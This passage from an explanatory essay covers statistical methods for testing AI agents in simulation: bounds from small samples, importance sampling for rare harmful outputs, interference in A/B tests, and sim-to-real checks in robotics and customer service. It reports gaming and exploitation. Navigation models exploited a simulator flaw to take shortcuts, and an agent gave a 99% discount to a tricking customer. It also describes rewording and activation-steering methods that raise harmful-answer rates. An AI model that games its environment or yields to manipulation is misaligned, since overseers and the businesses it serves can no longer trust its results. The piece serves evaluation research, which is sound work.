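| One agent is safer | Agent A invents fewer offers than agent B | Results for both agents in the same situations, and reason to think the order holds outside the test |
| The failure has a given rate | Agent A invents an offer in 2% of negotiations | Many cases, sampled in the proportions of real use |

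One case is enough to support the first claim, as long as the agent caused the failure. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents in workplaces simulated by language models, describes agents that had the right strategy but failed because the simulator invented rooms, dropped people from a roster or enforced rules that nobody had set.

A simulator can rank agents correctly even when its forecast failure rates are wrong. For example, a simulator that doubles every agent's failure rate still ranks the safest agent first.

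### What a small sample can rule out

If an agent fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
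| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The two models that refused the marching song in all 25 radio trials could still play it about one time in nine. Vending-Bench 2 usually uses five runs, and even if all five are clean, a failure could still ruin four businesses in ten.

Comparing two agents often takes more trials than people expect. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 5%, a tester needs about 430 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

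These figures assume independent trials, and the steps within one run are not independent. An agent that misreads its stock on Monday will probably still be wrong on Tuesday. For n runs of m steps each, the effective number of trials is about

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run. Five runs of 3,000 messages contain 15,000 messages, but if ρ is 0.1 they are worth only about 50 independent ones. Feedback loops tend to raise ρ, because one error makes the next more likely. The safest course is to count only whole runs that don't share a memory.

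The 11% limit also applies only to the request tested, and rewording a request can change the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword each harmful question 25 times, without designing the rewordings as tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the small model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

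### Estimating rare failures

To show directly that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 clean ones. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then sample k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

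Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe model does. A harmful answer that the unsafe model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding even one such failure in 500 tries.

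The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues propose extending it to conversations by multiplying the ratios for all the turns, with a simulated user writing the other side. This would be difficult for long loops. If each turn's ratio had a variance of just 0.1 around an average of 1, independently of the others, 1,000 conversations of 50 turns would carry about as much information as nine ordinary ones.

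*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies. It tries a set of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, searches nearby for worse ones, and repeats. If each of four stages keeps the worst tenth, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used the method to study extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

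The same idea could work for feedback loops. A tester could save each simulated business when its stock count was wrong by ten items, run several copies from that point, and save those copies again when the error reached fifty. The tester would use most of the budget on runs that were already going wrong and could still calculate how rare such runs were.

A third approach, used by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is to extrapolate from a small test. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces the bad behaviour, then take the ten highest values. On the scale ψ = −log(−log p), these values tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they extend the line to a much larger number. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were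 within a factor of ten of the true value.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is more useful than assuming that an unseen failure never happens. But Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution. A feedback loop breaks this assumption when the agent's conduct changes what people ask. For example, if the first 900 customers tell others about the discount codes, the method can't forecast the worst case among the next 90,000.

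### The café's change of model

More data would not fix every comparison. Petersson reports that the Stockholm café lost 6,000 (currency not specified in the talk) during Gemini's few months in charge, and it seemed to do better after GPT-5.5 took over. But the two models faced different conditions, so the effect of changing models can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed.

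Newspapers covered the café's opening, and Gemini, unlike GPT, had to handle the resulting demand. The publicity probably raised Gemini's sales, but it may also have attracted people who wanted to trick an AI, so we can't say which model it favoured. GPT also inherited whatever remained of Gemini's napkins and gloves, which would have reduced its costs. Andon Labs replaced Gemini partly because it was doing badly, and a business that changes managers after an unusually bad spell will often improve under anyone.

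The records of what each model did are more informative than the profits. Gemini agreed when a customer asked for a 99% discount. GPT refused to give an influencer something free in return for promotion to a claimed 17,000 followers. Petersson thought that might have been a good deal. Even these records don't allow a direct comparison, because the models received different requests. Andon Labs could fork the café and put both requests to both models.

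### When the two groups affect each other

An A/B test avoids this confounding by running both versions at once and assigning customers to them at random. It works if one customer's version doesn't affect another customer's result, but in a shared market it often does.

Suppose two cafés on a street have 50 customers each. One switches to a new agent that cuts prices, and the split becomes 65 to 35. In this test, the new agent appears to attract 30 more customers than the old one. But if both cafés switched, each might get 52, a gain of two. Most of the apparent benefit came from customers who moved from the café that kept the old agent.

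Shared memory causes a similar problem. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) describes the bias that arises when two recommenders learn from each other's data, and finds evidence of it in a large test on a global recommender system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) says such a test should measure the difference between giving everyone one algorithm and giving everyone the other.

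For feedback loops, sharing can hide the failure completely. Take two agents that each add one unit of new error per round, one with g = 1.1 and the other with g = 0.5. On its own, the first agent's error grows without limit and the second's levels off at 2. Now let them share a set of notes whose error is the average of theirs. The shared error follows

e(t+1) = 0.8·e(t) + 1,

which levels off at 5. The first agent's error settles at 6.5 and the second's at 3.5. The test ranks them correctly, but the agent that would run out of control looks merely worse.

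Separate memories would solve this, but each agent would then learn from only part of the data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the data together and weighting each record by how likely it is to come from each version. Weighting helps when a model trains on the data, but it doesn't prevent an agent from reading a misleading note.

Two versions of an agent can have separate memories and still share customers. Cluster randomisation separates the customers by assigning whole groups, such as cities, to one version. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) tested this design on Airbnb listings grouped into clusters. The researchers randomised some clusters as a whole and randomised listings individually in the others, then compared the estimated effects to see how much bias the clustering removed.

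An office would be a natural cluster for vending agents, but few companies have enough offices. With seven offices, there are only 35 ways to choose three for a new agent. Even if the new agent made no difference, those three would have the three best results by chance one time in 35.

A business with a single site can use a switchback experiment, which randomly alternates between versions over time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new algorithm, their behaviour affects the other drivers, so the company switches the whole city between the two algorithms, perhaps every hour or two for two weeks. Random switching would also have spread the café's publicity across both Gemini and GPT.

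The main difficulty is carryover, when one version's effects last into the other's turn. Bojinov and colleagues note that the effects of surge pricing usually fade within an hour or two. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding data from a period after each switch. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) adds that switchbacks are inefficient when an effect takes time to appear, and that a long experiment assumes the market stays much the same.

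These limits are serious for a slow feedback loop. If the agents with g = 1.1 and g = 0.5 took alternate rounds, each pair of rounds would shrink any error to 55% of its size, hiding the first agent's runaway growth. Each turn has to last long enough for the loop to develop, plus time for the previous agent's effects to fade. The tester can restore an agent's notes to an earlier state at each switch, but can't reset its customers. For a loop that takes two months, a year might allow only three or four useful turns.

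### How robotics compares simulation with reality

Roboticists can check whether a simulator ranks systems correctly by testing several systems in both simulation and the real world, then comparing the scores. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a real room, built a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation models in each, for 810 runs in total. Their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A value of 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

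The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every model succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but the real results varied widely. The simulator let robots slide along walls they hit, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but a real robot stops when it hits something. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844.

That improvement probably overstates how well the simulator would predict new models, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and chose the one that worked best for the same nine models in the same room. A fairer check would have tested the chosen settings on models that weren't used to choose them. Still, the sliding fault was real, and judging how lifelike the virtual room looked would not have revealed it.

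Because correlation alone can mislead, *SimFoundry* (2026) also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, this metric finds the largest real-world performance gap between that system and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across all systems. Suppose three robots succeed 80%, 79% and 40% of the time in the real world. Swapping the first two gives an average of 0.7 percentage points, while swapping the last two, which could lead someone to buy a much worse robot, gives 26.

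Newer simulators predict real results well on some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, with wider error bars for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 across all tasks. In one of its examples, a robot put a spoon in a bowl 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but the way it did so differed between the two. Similar scores can therefore hide different behaviour, which matters if the behaviour drives the feedback loop.

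### Has anyone done this for language-model agents?

The closest equivalent is a study from the Brazilian bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four deployed versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. A language model graded 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version for five kinds of failure. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, with one model playing the customer and another the tools, ranked the best version last.

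Four versions are too few to establish much. If the test and deployment scores were unrelated and normally distributed, four versions would still show a correlation of at least 0.74, in either direction, about 26% of the time by chance. A random ranking would put at least five of the six pairs of versions in the right order one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with 14.9% of them writing at least 200 words in a conversation, compared with 0.1% of real customers.

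Nubank then ran A/B tests on agents that had passed the simulation. Interference between customers is less of a worry because one person's missing card has little effect on another's. In the first test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with a broader card-management agent than with the old delivery agent. In the second, switching the broader agent to an open-weight Qwen model added another 8.8 points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

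These are good results for the bank but only a partial check of the simulator. The simulation compared the new card-management agent with earlier drafts of itself, while the live test compared it with the old delivery agent. Nubank also improved the Qwen agent's prompt after the first simulated comparison. The rejected candidates were never tested with real customers, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better.

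In the earlier comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, which covers more agents, the best simulated user ordered 30 of 36 pairs of agents correctly. Larger comparisons exist, but not against real users. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 agents and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a judge's scores in simulated conversations and an automatic check of the same tasks. But the judge favoured the worse of two agents much more often when they were nearly equal (95% interval 11.6% to 50%), and companies choosing between release candidates usually face such close comparisons. Agreement between two simulators is even weaker evidence, since both may have the same fault.

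None of these comparisons follows an agent for months. A simulator could rank short conversations well and still be wrong about which agent's mistakes will grow.

### Simulated profits and real losses

GPT-6 Astra finished its simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 with $15,515, while all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench lost money. The two tests have little in common, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the simulator's error.

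Much of the difference comes from how long the runs lasted. Astra's simulated gain, after subtracting its $500 starting balance, averages $41 a day, or about $132 over MMM-Bench's 77 hours. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 would also spend most of its first three days finding suppliers and waiting for stock, so it might well show a loss at that point too.

The businesses differ as well. A simulated vending machine already has customers, and a formula sets their demand. The MMM-Bench agents had to invent a product, build a website and pay for every visitor. They also ran on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

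Real vending machines would be a better comparison, and the gap may be smaller for them. Petersson says the company's machines didn't really work at first, "kind of worked" about six months later, and then became too easy. But people approved the purchases and sometimes intervened. To measure the simulator's error, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with the same tools and human help in a real office and in a simulation of it, then compare the results month by month.

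### A procedure for checking loops

Researchers have already carried out some of the steps that such a check needs, mostly on short interactions.

| Step | Already done | Apparently not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Record the forecast in advance | OpenAI, for single ChatGPT replies | A forecast of how an error will grow over many rounds |
| Simulate the model already in use | OpenAI, for chats and coding sessions; Alcobaça and colleagues, for customer service | The same for an agent that has run a business for months |
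| Compare the time to first failure, the growth by round and the final rate | Simulations alone measure all three | A comparison with the same measures from real use |
| Repeat after users adapt | OpenAI, tracking how rates changed during a model's use | A new forecast from a simulator updated to match the adapted users |

A forecast should give a range of outcomes and their probabilities, along with a simple forecast to compare it against. OpenAI's method predicted most large changes correctly, but comparing it with a forecast of no change showed that it was no more accurate overall.

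For the café, Andon Labs could copy the business's current state into a simulator while GPT-5.5 was running it, simulate the next month 100 times, and compare the results with the real month. If the real result fell outside the range of nearly all the simulated results, the simulator would need work. A result inside the range would be weaker evidence, because a simulator that predicted anything from bankruptcy to large profits would also pass. Andon Labs could penalise such vague forecasts by scoring them on the probability they gave to the real result. It would need scores from several months or several sites to judge the simulator reliably.

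Testing the current model first separates the simulator's own errors from those caused by the change of model, as OpenAI's replays did. If the simulator can't reproduce what GPT-5.5 is already doing, there is little reason to trust its forecast for a replacement. The tester should tune the simulator on some months and check it on others, to avoid the problem with the nine navigation models.

A simulator can match the final failure rate in deployment but get the timing of failures wrong. Suppose one agent has a 2.5% chance of its first failure in every round, while another never fails in the first ten rounds and then has a 5% chance in each. After 20 rounds, about 40% of each agent's runs have failed, but after ten rounds the figures are 22% and zero. A simulator with the wrong pattern would match the real rate at round 20 but badly mislead anyone planning a ten-round trial. Runs that end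 without a failure should stay in the analysis as "no failure so far", since dropping them would make failures seem to come sooner.

A tester could compare growth by planting the same harmless mistake in the simulated and the real business, such as a stock count that is ten cans too high. If the count is still wrong by five cans after one round of restocking and by two or three after the next, g is about 0.5. The simulated and real values of g should be close. This method would also work for agents that rarely make serious mistakes on their own, although small errors may be easier to correct than large ones.

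People's behavior toward an agent changes over time. In Anthropic's office shop, customers learned to use one another's discount codes, and later grew tired of haggling. A simulator fitted to the first month would have missed both changes. After a few months, the tester should refit the simulated customers to recent records, make a new forecast and compare it with the next month of real use. If the simulator has to be refitted every time, it may still be useful for forecasting a month ahead but not a year ahead.
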